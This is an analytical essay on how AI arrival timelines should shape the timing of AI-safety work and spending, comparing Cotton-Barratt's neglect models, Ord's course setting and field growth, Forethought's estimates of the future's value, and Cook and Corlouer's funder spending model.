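In a reply to Ord on the EA Forum, a commenter argues that most people should focus on early AI anyway. The commenter puts a 50 percent chance on the full automation of AI research within five years, and expects work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late AI would be if it comes early. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes no such carry-over. If each hour on AI-soon also counted as half an hour on AI-later, but not the reverse, the ratio of the value of an hour on AI-soon to that of an hour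 on AI-later would rise only from 3.3 to 3.8. But someone whose own estimates gave a ratio of 0.5 would reach 1, a tie. So carry-over matters most to people who would otherwise have chosen to prepare for late AI.

In another reply, a commenter disputes that safety professionals already hedge enough, arguing that they do too much research on making AI safe and too little work on delaying its arrival, even though early AI would leave the research little time to succeed. The 2015 model can't represent work on delay, because such work changes p(S) and p(L), which the model treats as fixed.

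### The value of the future that is saved

In Cotton-Barratt's model, preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in a January 2026 Forethought note. They compare three dates for fully automating AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The first two both count as AI-soon under Cotton-Barratt's 2015 definitions.

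The value of reducing the risk that AI takes over is then a product:

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

The future could go badly for reasons other than AI takeover, and how likely those are may depend on when AI arrives. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities, each assuming that AI does not take over and that the earlier items in the list went well. The last row shows the product of each person's four estimates.

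| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
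| Those values surviving reflection and bargaining with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

The note itself prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, which does not match the four probabilities above it.

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as it is if AI arrives in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. Forethought rounds this to 30 to 50 percent more. Power is more likely to end up in very few hands if AI arrives in 2027, and authoritarian governments are more likely to shape the future if it arrives in 2045. Taylor's products are roughly four times as large as MacAskill's, but only the ratios affect the choice between dates, and those are close.

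A person should therefore prepare for AI arriving in 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more in that case than if it arrived in 2035. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition, but is less convinced that funders do. New projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars before 2027. If AI arrives later, organisations have time to grow, and funders may be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers.

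Cotton-Barratt's formula helps to explain the difference, although the note does not use it. The forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, cites growth of 10 to 20 percent a year in the number of effective altruists between 2015 and 2020, and of 24 percent a year in committed money, excluding funds from the failed crypto exchange FTX. If the total amount of safety work grows by 10 to 25 percent a year, it will be between 2.1 and 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Under logarithmic returns, an hour of research done now is then 2.1 to 6 times as valuable if AI arrives in 2027 as it is if AI arrives in 2035. This outweighs the future being worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI arrives in 2035. If a funder's money grows as fast as the field, however, the funder can provide the same share of the total at either date. Neglect then gives no reason to favour 2027,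 so the more valuable future makes 2035 the higher priority.

The two calculations also measure different things. Cotton-Barratt's measures the value of one extra unit of work done now, while Forethought's measures the value of everything a person or funder could achieve by the time AI arrives. A young researcher could reasonably find that this month's work is most valuable if AI arrives early, even though most of the good they can do over a career depends on AI arriving late.

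In their note, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour dates around 2045 for work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely when the world has had longer to prepare.

They place little trust in their numbers. They first expected the future to be better if AI arrived later, but changed their minds while making the estimates, partly because they had underrated how much more likely China is to lead if AI comes late. They say they could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their main point is that the comparison should include the value of the future.

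### How much of this prose had already covered

Cotton-Barratt's overview states the core argument in a few plain sentences. The date is uncertain, an early date leaves less time for work, and returns diminish, so extra work is worth more if the date is early. This explains why neglect can outweigh a low probability, so it belongs in category (a). The formula adds a threshold, which belongs in category (b). Given the median estimates of the other inputs, neglect outweighs the low probability if AI-later receives more than about three times as much work as AI-soon. The threshold is useful because four of the five colleagues gave a figure above it, and because it shows critics which number to dispute.

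The idea that a better future is more worth saving doesn't need a formal model, but multiplying by Forethought's extra term shows that the effect is modest compared with plausible differences in neglect.

The rule about averaging 1/r is the strongest candidate for (c) so far. It follows directly from the formula and can change the result several-fold. The intuitive method, which is to imagine a typical future and ask how crowded the field will be, gives the wrong answer. Cotton-Barratt mentions the rule in passing but never applies it to the estimates.

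Without using a formal model, Delaney lists four reasons to act as if AI will come early and five to act as if it will come late. Delaney says it is hard to know how they balance out, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is earlier than the median. Cotton-Barratt's formula is a way to weigh such reasons, but with inputs as uncertain as those of 2015, it would not produce a more precise date than Delaney's guess.

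## Early work that improves or enlarges later work

An hour of work today can also do good through the hours that come after it. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the essay that began the sequence, describes three ways this can happen:

- *Course setting* means finding a better direction for the whole effort and moving the effort onto it. In Ord's example, a community is training specialists for one particular risk when it should be building up people who could work on several.
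- *Self-improvement* means lastingly raising the capacity of a person or organisation, with little upkeep afterwards. A degree, better time management and political influence all count, and so does making an organisation less likely to collapse.
- *Field growth* means increasing the labour or money available later, for example by recruiting, fundraising or investing.

Ord recommends doing all three early. He guesses that an hour spent now on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value, but does not say what he is comparing it with. If he means an hour of early research, the hour could be worth ten hours of early research. If he means an hour of later research, it could be worth more than a hundred, because he also guesses that early research has less than a tenth of its later value.

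### What a delay costs

The three kinds of work lose value at different speeds when people put them off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI arrives in twelve years and the field's labour doubles every three years. The four three-year periods then contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of labour, or 15 in all.

A better course raises the value of all the labour still to come. If people correct the course three years late, they miss the gain only on the first unit of labour. That unit is 1/15 of the total, so they lose just under 7 percent of the gain.

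Self-improvement produces a single, lasting increase in productivity. Someone who works the same hours every year and improves three years late loses three of twelve years of higher productivity, or 25 percent of the benefit.

Recruiting people earlier adds more work because growth compounds. Suppose a group of recruits does one unit of work in its first three years and brings in others at the same rate as the rest of the field, so the work doubles every three years. If the group joins now, it adds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units before AI arrives. If it joins three years later, it adds 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, or 53 percent less.

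| Early work | Gain lost by waiting 3 years | Gain lost by waiting 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | 7% | 20% |
| Self-improvement | 25% | 50% |
| Field growth | 53% | 80% |

Ord suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. The table supports putting recruitment first, but course setting can best wait because the field is growing, and most of the labour that a better course would improve is still to come. If the field stayed the same size, a three-year delay would lose 25 percent of the gain from course setting.

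The 7 percent loss assumes that a large field is as easy to redirect as a small one. If a tenth of the later labour could no longer switch after three years, perhaps because people had trained for the wrong problem, the loss would rise to 16 percent. Ord's essay argues only that a correction is more beneficial the earlier it happens. In a summary posted under the essay in 2023, a forum user called Lizka gave a different reason, that a big effort is harder to redirect later on. Lizka was also summarising a later Twitter thread by Ord, so the point may come from there. The two reasons imply different amounts of urgency, and someone who hears only that course setting should come early cannot tell which reason applies.

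The 7 percent figure also depends on everyone knowing when AI will arrive. Suppose it could arrive after three, six, nine or twelve years. A three-year delay would lose all of the gain if AI arrived after three years, a third if it arrived after six, a seventh after nine and a fifteenth after twelve. Under logarithmic returns, a small percentage improvement is worth the same at every date, so the average loss is 39 percent if the four dates are equally likely.

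Waiting also has a benefit, because nearsightedness affects course setting as well as research. People may pick the wrong new direction now, and they will know more in three years. If AI is certain to arrive in twelve years, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50 percent to at least 54 percent. If AI is equally likely to arrive on any of the four dates, the chance would have to rise to at least 81 percent. People could also change direction now and correct it later, as long as the field stays easy to redirect.

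The main drawback of self-improvement is the time it takes. If a three-year degree raises someone's output by half, it increases their total output before AI arrives only if AI is more than nine years away. With twelve years to go, the graduate does the equivalent of 13.5 years of untrained work instead of 12, and with eight years to go, 7.5 instead of 8.

### How long growth can continue

According to Ord, money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Fundraising can produce faster growth, but only until the fundraisers have used up a large share of the easy opportunities. A movement could grow by more than 10 percent a year until most of the naturally interested people have joined. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours later.

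An hour of recruiting can yield a hundred hours of labour only if there is enough time. If it initially brings in one hour, growth of 20 percent a year takes 25 years to turn that into a hundred, and growth of 10 percent takes 48. In 2014 Ord placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away, so a hundred hours was possible. His current median date is 12 years away, and by then growth of 20 percent a year would turn one hour into about nine.

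Some movements have grown much faster. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. After 17 years it had more than 10,000 members. To reach 10,000 from two founders in that time, it had to grow by an average of about 65 percent a year. But Ord is looking back at a success, and examples like this leave out movements that stalled or collapsed.

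Ord's 2014 essay takes into account that growth eventually levels off. It describes an organisation that raises $10,000 a year and becomes able to raise $1,000,000 a year. If the organisation grows quickly and then spends a long time at the higher level, Ord suggests treating the change as self-improvement. Each further year of delay then costs another $990,000, whereas during exponential growth the cost compounds. Ord also warns that growing too fast could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse.

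The day after the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the growth of safety work. The commenter argued that if the amount of work is increasing, someone who works early does a larger fraction of the total, especially if AI arrives in 10 years rather than 50. This was a prose version of the main argument of Cotton-Barratt's report, which appeared a year later.

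Another commenter questioned whether growth and research are alternatives, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord's essay similarly concedes that early research can earn academic credibility and help with fundraising, although he counts these as benefits to growth and not as a separate reason for early research.

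### Cotton-Barratt's second model

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do. The second assumes the opposite extreme, that all future work grows from past work.

Let h(X) be the amount of work people have already done on problem X, and suppose the total grows exponentially at rate *g*. After *T* years, the total will be h(X) × e^(gT). If somebody does a small extra amount ε now, the total will instead be (h(X) + ε) × e^(gT). So if ε is 1 percent of h(X), the total will be 1 percent higher at every later date.

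Under logarithmic returns, the chance of success rises in proportion to the increase in the logarithm of the total:

ln[(h + ε) × e^(gT)] − ln[h × e^(gT)] = ln(1 + ε/h) ≈ ε/h

The result does not depend on the arrival date *T*. The extra hour grows into more labour the longer the wait, but everyone else's labour grows by the same factor, which reduces the value of each additional hour by exactly enough to cancel the gain.

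The value of an extra hour is therefore the probability of facing the problem divided by the work already done on it, which gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

where S is AI-soon and L is AI-later. Five researchers at the institute estimated h(L)/h(S) as 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. With the median of 3, and the same median of 0.22 for the probabilities as before, the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. An hour on AI-later is now worth about one and a half times as much as an hour on AI-soon, whereas the first model's 3.3 favoured AI-soon.

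The appendix also multiplies the result by the ratio of the two problems' growth rates, which Cotton-Barratt omits from the main version because it is probably close to 1. The derivation above does not produce this factor because gT appears in both logarithms and cancels.

The relevance factor has also disappeared. Cotton-Barratt doesn't explain why, but people recruited today can presumably choose what to work on once the problem is clearer.

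The first model counts both past and future work towards neglect, while the second counts only past work. Under the second model, it is therefore right to judge neglect by the resources already spent, provided that future work grows in proportion to past work.

Ord had written that 25 to 35 years would produce "a large potential benefit for course setting, self-improvement, and growth". In Cotton-Barratt's second model, growth work has the same value however long the wait, but a longer wait makes work that attracts nobody less valuable, because such work becomes a smaller part of the total. If the field grows tenfold before AI arrives, an hour that contributes to growth is worth ten times as much as one that does not, and if the field grows a hundredfold, it is worth a hundred times as much.

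This affects the choice of which arrival date to prepare for, but not the choice between recruiting and research for a given date, which depends only on the ratio. Ord's wording suggests that recruiting for late AI has an advantage because there is more time for the growth, but under Cotton-Barratt's assumptions it has no such advantage.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The report weakly suggests more focus on AI-soon and notes that better estimates of the inputs could be valuable. It also concludes that work on AI-soon and AI-later is of similar value, since neither is more valuable than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity on either side can be the better choice. The report concludes that work on AI-later is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, so people should design it to do that.

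The result of 0.66 is even less secure than the 3.3. With p(S)/p(L) at its median, the five estimates of past work give 0.22, 0.33, 0.66, 1.43 and 2.2, so two of the five favour AI-soon. The median result would be 3 if AI-soon and AI-later were equally likely, which is closer to Ord's current forecast. The estimates of past work are also out of date, because much of the safety research since 2015 has studied language models. That research presumably helps more with early AI, so h(L)/h(S) may have fallen a lot.

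### Adding the plateau

Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on both problems keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. The report says this assumption is probably unrealistic and favours AI-later, but does not work out by how much.

A small extension gives the size of the effect. Suppose the field grows exponentially at rate *g*, then levels off and does a constant amount of work per year for τ years before AI arrives. A 1 percent boost today brings the field to its plateau slightly sooner, but the boost stops compounding there. By the time AI arrives, total work is higher by only

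1/(1 + gτ) percent

If the field doubles every three years while it is growing, *g* is 0.23. The 1 percent then falls to 0.3 percent after ten years on the plateau and to 0.13 percent after thirty.

If the field levels off before AI arrives only in the AI-later scenario, Cotton-Barratt's ratio becomes 0.66 × (1 + gτ), where g is the field's growth rate before the plateau and τ is the length of the plateau in years. The ratio passes 1 when the plateau lasts a little over two years if the field had been doubling every three years, or about five and a half years if it had been growing 10 percent a year.

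AI-later is 20 to 70 years away, and a field that doubled every three years for 45 years would end up about 33,000 times as large. Growth would almost certainly level off at some point, and a plateau of a few years is enough to make the second model favour AI-soon. The model leaves out this plateau, but Ord's essay, which has no equations, had included it.

The other questionable assumption is that growth comes from the field's own past work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations working on AI safety policy, governance and advocacy. A straight line fits this staff growth since 2010 well. The analysis also gives a growth rate of about 30 percent a year, but this must be an average, because the percentage falls each year when growth is linear. For technical safety staff, an exponential curve of 21 percent a year fits best.

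Linear growth means that about as many people join when the field is large as when it is small. If policy work grows this way, an extra person in 2015 would have raised the total by one person, not by a constant percentage. The same analysis shows non-technical work accelerating around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that outside events bring in many of the recruits. Such growth still makes later hours less valuable, but early work does not cause it.

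### A stock that grows and work that decays

In Cotton-Barratt's two models, an hour of work either has no effect on growth or contributes fully to it. In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, a funder chooses when to stop building capacity and start using it. The funder has a stock *K* of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge, and can spend it at a rate *x* to produce a stock *C* of direct work, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems or asking AI developers and policymakers for favours.

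The two stocks change over time as follows:

- rate of change of *K* = rK − x
- rate of change of *C* = c × x^0.3 − 0.5C

Here *r* is the growth rate of the stock, which starts at 40 percent a year and falls towards 20 percent. The exponent 0.3 gives each year's spending the same diminishing returns as research spending in the main model. The factor *c* falls over time as more people compete to influence AI development, and direct work loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year.

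Cook and Corlouer call spending the stock "crunching" and a period of heavy spending "crunch time". The chance of success is an S-shaped function of *C* at the moment AI arrives. If the funder spent half of the stock over one year and AI arrived that year, they guess the chance of success would be 50 percent in the easy case, 25 percent in the medium case and 10 percent in the hard case.

At 20 percent growth the stock doubles in less than four years, while direct work loses half its value in about 17 months. Ideally, the funder would convert the stock just before AI arrives. Since nobody knows when that will be, the funder spends a little each year from the start, and more if the median date is 2030. Under the model's optimal plan, spending is heaviest around the time people expect AI.

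In every case, however, the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely year for AI to arrive. A commenter on the EA Forum called this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it might be a reason to reject the model.

Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting makes sense as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of AI arriving falls. Suppose there is a 6 percent chance of AI this year and a 5.7 percent chance next year, and the stock grows by 20 percent. A unit spent now has a 6 percent chance of helping. If the funder waits, it will have 1.2 units to spend, each with a 5.7 percent chance of helping, which is equivalent to one unit with a 6.8 percent chance. Waiting is therefore better, even though the yearly probability of AI arriving has already peaked.

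The most likely arrival year is much earlier than the median, which also makes the result less strange than it looks. Cook and Corlouer use log-normal curves for the arrival date, which rise quickly and then fall slowly. The table shows what such curves imply when they match the dates they entered for this model, counting from 2022.

| Median date | Likeliest year | Steepest fall in yearly probability |
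|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 2024 | 14% a year |
| 2040 | about 2027 | 6% a year |
| 2050 | about 2033 | 4% a year |

If the median date is 2040, spending could peak in 2035, eight years after the most likely year and five years before the median. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different spending model, in which the recommended rate is about 30 percent of capital per decade near the median date and less in later decades. The two results are compatible, because a peak near the median also comes after the most likely year.

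The table shows another problem with the explanation. The stock always grows by at least 20 percent a year, which is faster than the probability ever falls, even after adding Cook and Corlouer's 2 percent a year for other catastrophes. Comparing the two would therefore always favour waiting another year. Something else must make spending peak, presumably the S-shaped curve, which flattens once the funder has done enough direct work.

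The result follows from the assumptions and does not refute the model, but its reliability depends on the assumed growth of 20 to 40 percent a year. There would be much less reason to wait if the field had stopped growing. Cook and Corlouer add that their curves assign very little probability to AI arriving in the first few years, and that a higher probability would mean more spending at the start.

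The stock *K* in the alternate model also grows without anybody working on it; the funder only has to leave it alone. In Ord's essay, growth takes work, and an hour of recruiting takes an hour away from research. Cook and Corlouer put more weight on their main model partly because users of the alternate model have to sort activities into those that build capacity and those that use it up, and many activities do both. For example, a student who spends a year testing current AI systems produces short-lived results and also becomes a better researcher.

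### The view from 2026

On 16 January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who chooses which posts the EA Forum features, featured Ord's essay again. He asked readers whether the community had allocated its resources correctly since 2014, or should have focused more on funding, power, general expertise, and its own size and cohesion. He added a poll on whether the community should have invested more in growth and less in research over the last decade.

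Three readers gave reasons for their answers, and all three seem to lean towards growth. One was wary of being too confident, because the community had been a clear success, but thought it still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems. This reader also thought resources had repeatedly moved away from projects that were growing well. Another pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. The third thought people who expect AI soon have more influence over the discussion than their arguments justify.

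Three replies on the community's own forum are weak evidence. Members may also overrate the benefits of growing their community, and the poll was about effective altruism as a whole, not just AI safety.

The growth figures give a rough check on Ord's guess of a tenfold gain. At 21 percent a year, the number of technical safety staff would have grown about tenfold in twelve years. An extra recruit in 2014 would be worth about ten people today if everyone in the field brought in others at that rate. But if many people joined because of ChatGPT, they would have joined without the early recruit, who then deserves credit for fewer than ten.

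The poll's wording also presents growth and research as alternatives. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, all work contributes to the field's growth, so moving people from research to recruiting gains nothing. If instead research attracts nobody and the field will grow tenfold before AI arrives, an hour of recruiting is worth ten times an hour of research. Judging the last decade would require knowing how many people joined because of published research and how many because of deliberate recruiting.

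### What the equations added

Course setting belongs in category (a). Ord described it in prose, and none of the equations represents it. The sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is enough to show that growth makes a correction less urgent.

Self-improvement also belongs in (a). Cook and Corlouer's alternate model combines skills and people in one growing stock, so it loses Ord's distinction between a one-time gain and compounding growth.

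Field growth belongs in (b) because, with the median estimates in Cotton-Barratt's second model, the choice between AI-soon and AI-later depends on whether work attracts more work. The finding that the value of a boost does not depend on the arrival date is a good candidate for (c). Cotton-Barratt presents it as a consequence of combining logarithmic returns with exponential growth, and Ord had suggested otherwise in prose. However, the finding holds only while growth continues, so Ord's remark about the plateau was a better guide than the equation for late AI.

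The timing of the spending peak also belongs in (c), since Cook and Corlouer found it by running their model. It is less useful in practice than it first appears, because much of the surprise comes from the gap between the most likely date and the median date.

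## Spending schedules and research that takes many steps

Cook and Corlouer's main model is the best candidate for showing that calculation can lead to new findings. Several of its results have no counterpart in the earlier essays, and some go against common sense.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI and chooses how much to spend each year. The funder can buy both *research*, which would help people make an AI system safe if they had full control over it, and *influence* over how companies develop AI, for example through personal contacts or legislation.

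### The equations

Three stocks change over time: money M, research R and influence I.

- rate of change of M = rM − x_R − x_I
- rate of change of R = x_R^0.3 × R^α + λ_R × R
- rate of change of I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 + λ_I × I

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly amounts spent on research and influence. Money starts at $4 billion and grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 percent. The exponents, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, set how quickly returns to each year's spending diminish. Doubling a year's budget increases that year's gain by 23 percent for research and 15 percent for influence. The exponent α, which is 0 by default, describes how existing research affects the cost of new research.

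Influence differs from research in three ways. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, which the factor I^0.3 represents. Influence also fades faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years against 23 for research. And it takes more effort to gain as more groups compete for it. The factor c represents how much influence a given effort produces. The model's default inputs set c at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, with an eventual fall to 0.02.

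Research and influence combine into *preparedness*, S:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number γ sets how important research is relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if ρ is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits the total. The default is 0.3, because Cook and Corlouer think the problem is mainly technical but that solving it in practice requires influencing AI developers.

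If AI arrives in year *t*, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50 percent when preparedness equals S₀, and *l* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability of AI arriving at time *t*, and *d* is a discount of 2 percent a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. So U is the chance that AI goes well, averaged over the possible arrival dates and slightly discounted. Any money left when AI arrives counts for nothing.

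### How much to spend

The table shows the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. In every case, roughly half goes to research and half to influence. The three difficulty levels use different inputs for the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 and for the steepness of the curve.

| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Steepness *l* | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
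|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 8% or 6% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

Some of the hard cases have more than one figure because the article is inconsistent. One passage gives 8 percent for 2040 and about 5 percent for 2050, the next gives 6 and 9 percent, and a third gives 6.5 percent for 2050. So it isn't clear whether a later date lowers spending when the problem is hard.

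Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3 percent a year, well below all of these rates. They compared each schedule with a simple plan of spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence forever. With a 2030 median, the best schedule they found raises U by 38 or 39 percent in the easy and medium cases and by 12 percent in the hard case. With a 2050 median, it raises U by about 12 percent in the easy and medium cases and by less than 2 percent in the hard case. (The article also says that the gain is around 30 percent for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2040 median, but its own table gives 14.9 percent.)

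The exponents make the gains small compared with the increases in spending. A funder who spends 35 percent a year instead of 5 percent spends seven times as much at first, but research progresses only 1.8 times as fast and influence grows about 1.5 times as fast.

### Why a harder problem can mean faster or slower spending

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer note this difference but don't explain it. The S-shaped curve is probably the reason.

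Near the bottom of the curve, each unit of preparedness is worth more than the one before, and near the top each is worth less. The inputs in the table imply that the funder starts 5.5 units short of a 50 percent chance in the easy case, 22 units short in the medium case and 64 units short in the hard case. A unit at the middle of the curve is worth 1.3 times as much as one where the funder starts in the easy case, and 6.5 times as much in the hard case.

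If each unit of preparedness is worth more than the last, being slightly prepared at every date achieves little, so the funder should concentrate on the period when AI is most likely to arrive. That means spending fast if AI will probably come soon, and otherwise saving while the money grows. If each unit is worth less than the last, the funder does better to be fairly well prepared at every date, and the best spending rate depends less on the forecast of when AI will arrive.

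A small example reproduces the reversal. Suppose AI arrives either early or late, and money saved for the late date grows by half. The example also assumes that early work is no use later, which exaggerates how fast influence fades. The chance of success is proportional to the square root of spending if the problem is easy, and to the square of spending if it is hard.

| Chance that AI arrives early | Best share to spend early, easy problem | Best share to spend early, hard problem |
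|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

The reversal depends on the returns curve. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, doubling the work is worth the same however hard the problem is, so moving the whole range of difficulty up or down would not change the best schedule.

The reversal also requires the funder to know how hard the problem is. A funder who thinks the three cases are equally likely has to choose one schedule for all of them, and the average of three S-curves with different midpoints rises more gradually than a single steep one. Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from ignorance about difficulty, so a funder who is very unsure how hard the problem is should probably give little weight to the reversal.

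### When to save and when to rush

The same curve explains why a richer funder should spend a larger share of its money each year. A rich funder can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while a poorer one has to save first.

U is 0.317 with the default $4 billion, 0.092 with a tenth of that, and 0.668 with ten times as much. The first tenfold increase adds 0.225 and the second adds 0.351, whereas with logarithmic returns they would add the same amount.

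Cook and Corlouer also found cases where the funder should save for later dates even if AI will probably arrive by 2030. This requires a low chance of success today, a big improvement that the funder could reach within a few decades, and a low discount rate. Influence must also either stay fairly cheap or not matter much. In their example, the chance of success is 0.1 percent today, and the curve is twice as steep as in the ordinary hard case. A unit of preparedness is then worth 250 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start, so it is worth giving up on the early dates.

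The opposite case is a funder who expects AI around 2050 but should spend heavily now. A high discount rate is enough to justify this. Spending early can also be right when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes much more expensive. The paper calls for more people to investigate this case, because the opportunity to buy cheap influence will not last.

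### A simpler funder

A stripped-down version of the model helps to show which assumptions produce the high spending rates. Suppose the funder buys only research, each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, and AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year. At the best schedule, a dollar must do the same expected good in whichever year the funder spends it. A saved dollar grows at rate *r*, but it loses value at rate *h* + *d* because AI or another catastrophe may come first. With the exponent 0.3, the two balance if spending changes by (r − h − d)/0.7 a year, and the money lasts if the funder always spends this share of it:

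(h + d − 0.3r) / 0.7

If money grows at 8.5 percent, this is 11.6 percent a year for a 2030 median and 4.7 percent for a 2040 median, counting from 2022. Steady depreciation doesn't change the result, because it reduces the value of each year's spending in the same proportion.

If the funder buys only influence, and its price keeps rising by about 8 percent a year, as in the default inputs, where *c* fell from 0.9 in 2017 to 0.6 in 2022, the rising price adds to the urgency in the same way as *h* and *d*. With the exponent 0.2 for influence, the best rates become 21 percent for 2030 and 15 percent for 2040.

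So for a funder who expects AI around 2040, the case for fast spending may rest mostly on the rising price of influence. The default inputs for that price are guesses at its value in each of three years and its final level. A funder who thinks influence over AI companies will stay affordable has reason to spend much more slowly than the schedule in the table.

The formula and the full model give opposite results about growth. In the formula, faster growth is a reason to wait, so if money grows at 5 percent instead of 8.5, the best spending rate for a 2040 median rises from 4.7 to 6.2 percent. In the full model, Cook and Corlouer find that slower growth lowers the best rate. The likely reason is again the S-shaped curve, since a funder whose money will grow slowly is in a similar position to one who starts with less. Without that curve, they could well have found the opposite.

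### A warning before AI arrives

The model can include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AI will arrive. U is 36 percent higher than with no warning if the funder can then spend 10 percent of the remaining money over six months, and 56 percent higher if the funder can spend 20 percent over a year.

In the model, the possibility of a warning leads the funder to spend more beforehand, even though the funder could save the money and spend it after the warning. Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should learn to recognise when AI is close and have a plan for what follows.

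Their assumptions about the warning period may explain this. For those last months, they use exponents on spending of only 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence. A funder with a hundredth of the money could still do 79 percent as much last-minute research and gain 63 percent as much influence, so saving a large reserve adds little. Earlier research, however, makes last-minute research more productive. Doubling the stock of research before the warning raises research output during it by 23 percent. A warning therefore increases the value of work the funder has already done.

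This result depends on the inputs. The possibility of a warning could become a reason to save if a large reserve could pay for a lot of useful research in the last months, for example by renting computing power for AI systems that do safety research.

The sizes of the gains are also unreliable, because a commenter on the EA Forum found that the comparison between ordinary and last-minute research depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $1 million a year. In millions, that is 1, and both 1^0.3 (for an ordinary year) and 1^0.05 (for the warning period) equal 1. In dollars, it is 1,000,000, and the same exponents give about 63 and 2. Switching from millions to dollars thus makes last-minute research look about 30 times less effective relative to ordinary research. This problem doesn't affect the schedules in the main table, since they assume no warning.

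### Research that takes many steps

*Serial depth* is the number of research steps that people must do one after another. Ord compares such research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If avoiding a risk takes a long series of discoveries, adding people at the end will not make up for a late start.

Ord was less sure about this effect than any other in the 2014 essay. He was confident that nobody should save all the research for the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years earlier it should begin. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how to weigh serial depth against the danger of starting early on the wrong problem.

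The exponent 0.3 in Cook and Corlouer's research equation captures part of the idea. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money. Spending 10 units a year for ten years gives

10 × 10^0.3 = 20 units of research

while spending all 100 in one year gives

100^0.3 = 4 units of research.

Spreading the money over ten years yields five times as much research as spending it all in one year. Interest does little to close the gap. If the funder first invested the 100 units for ten years at 8.5 percent and then spent everything in one year, it would get about 5 units of research. To get 20 units of research in a single year, it would need 21,500 units of money.

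Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it, for several reasons. In the mathematical model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), knowledge advances faster in a larger community, but each researcher has to spend more time catching up on what the others have found. Another reason is duplication. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes laboratories staffed by AI agents that share their papers with each other. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 percent accuracy on their task, while one working in sequence reached 78.2 percent with 40 papers. The parallel laboratories passed each level of accuracy sooner, but at a higher total cost. This fits the general pattern but can't confirm an exponent of 0.3, because the last few points of accuracy may be hard for anyone to gain.

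None of this is quite what Ord meant, because diminishing returns do not set a minimum time. A standard formula from computing does. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies it to people working with AI agents, gives it as

speed-up from N workers = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

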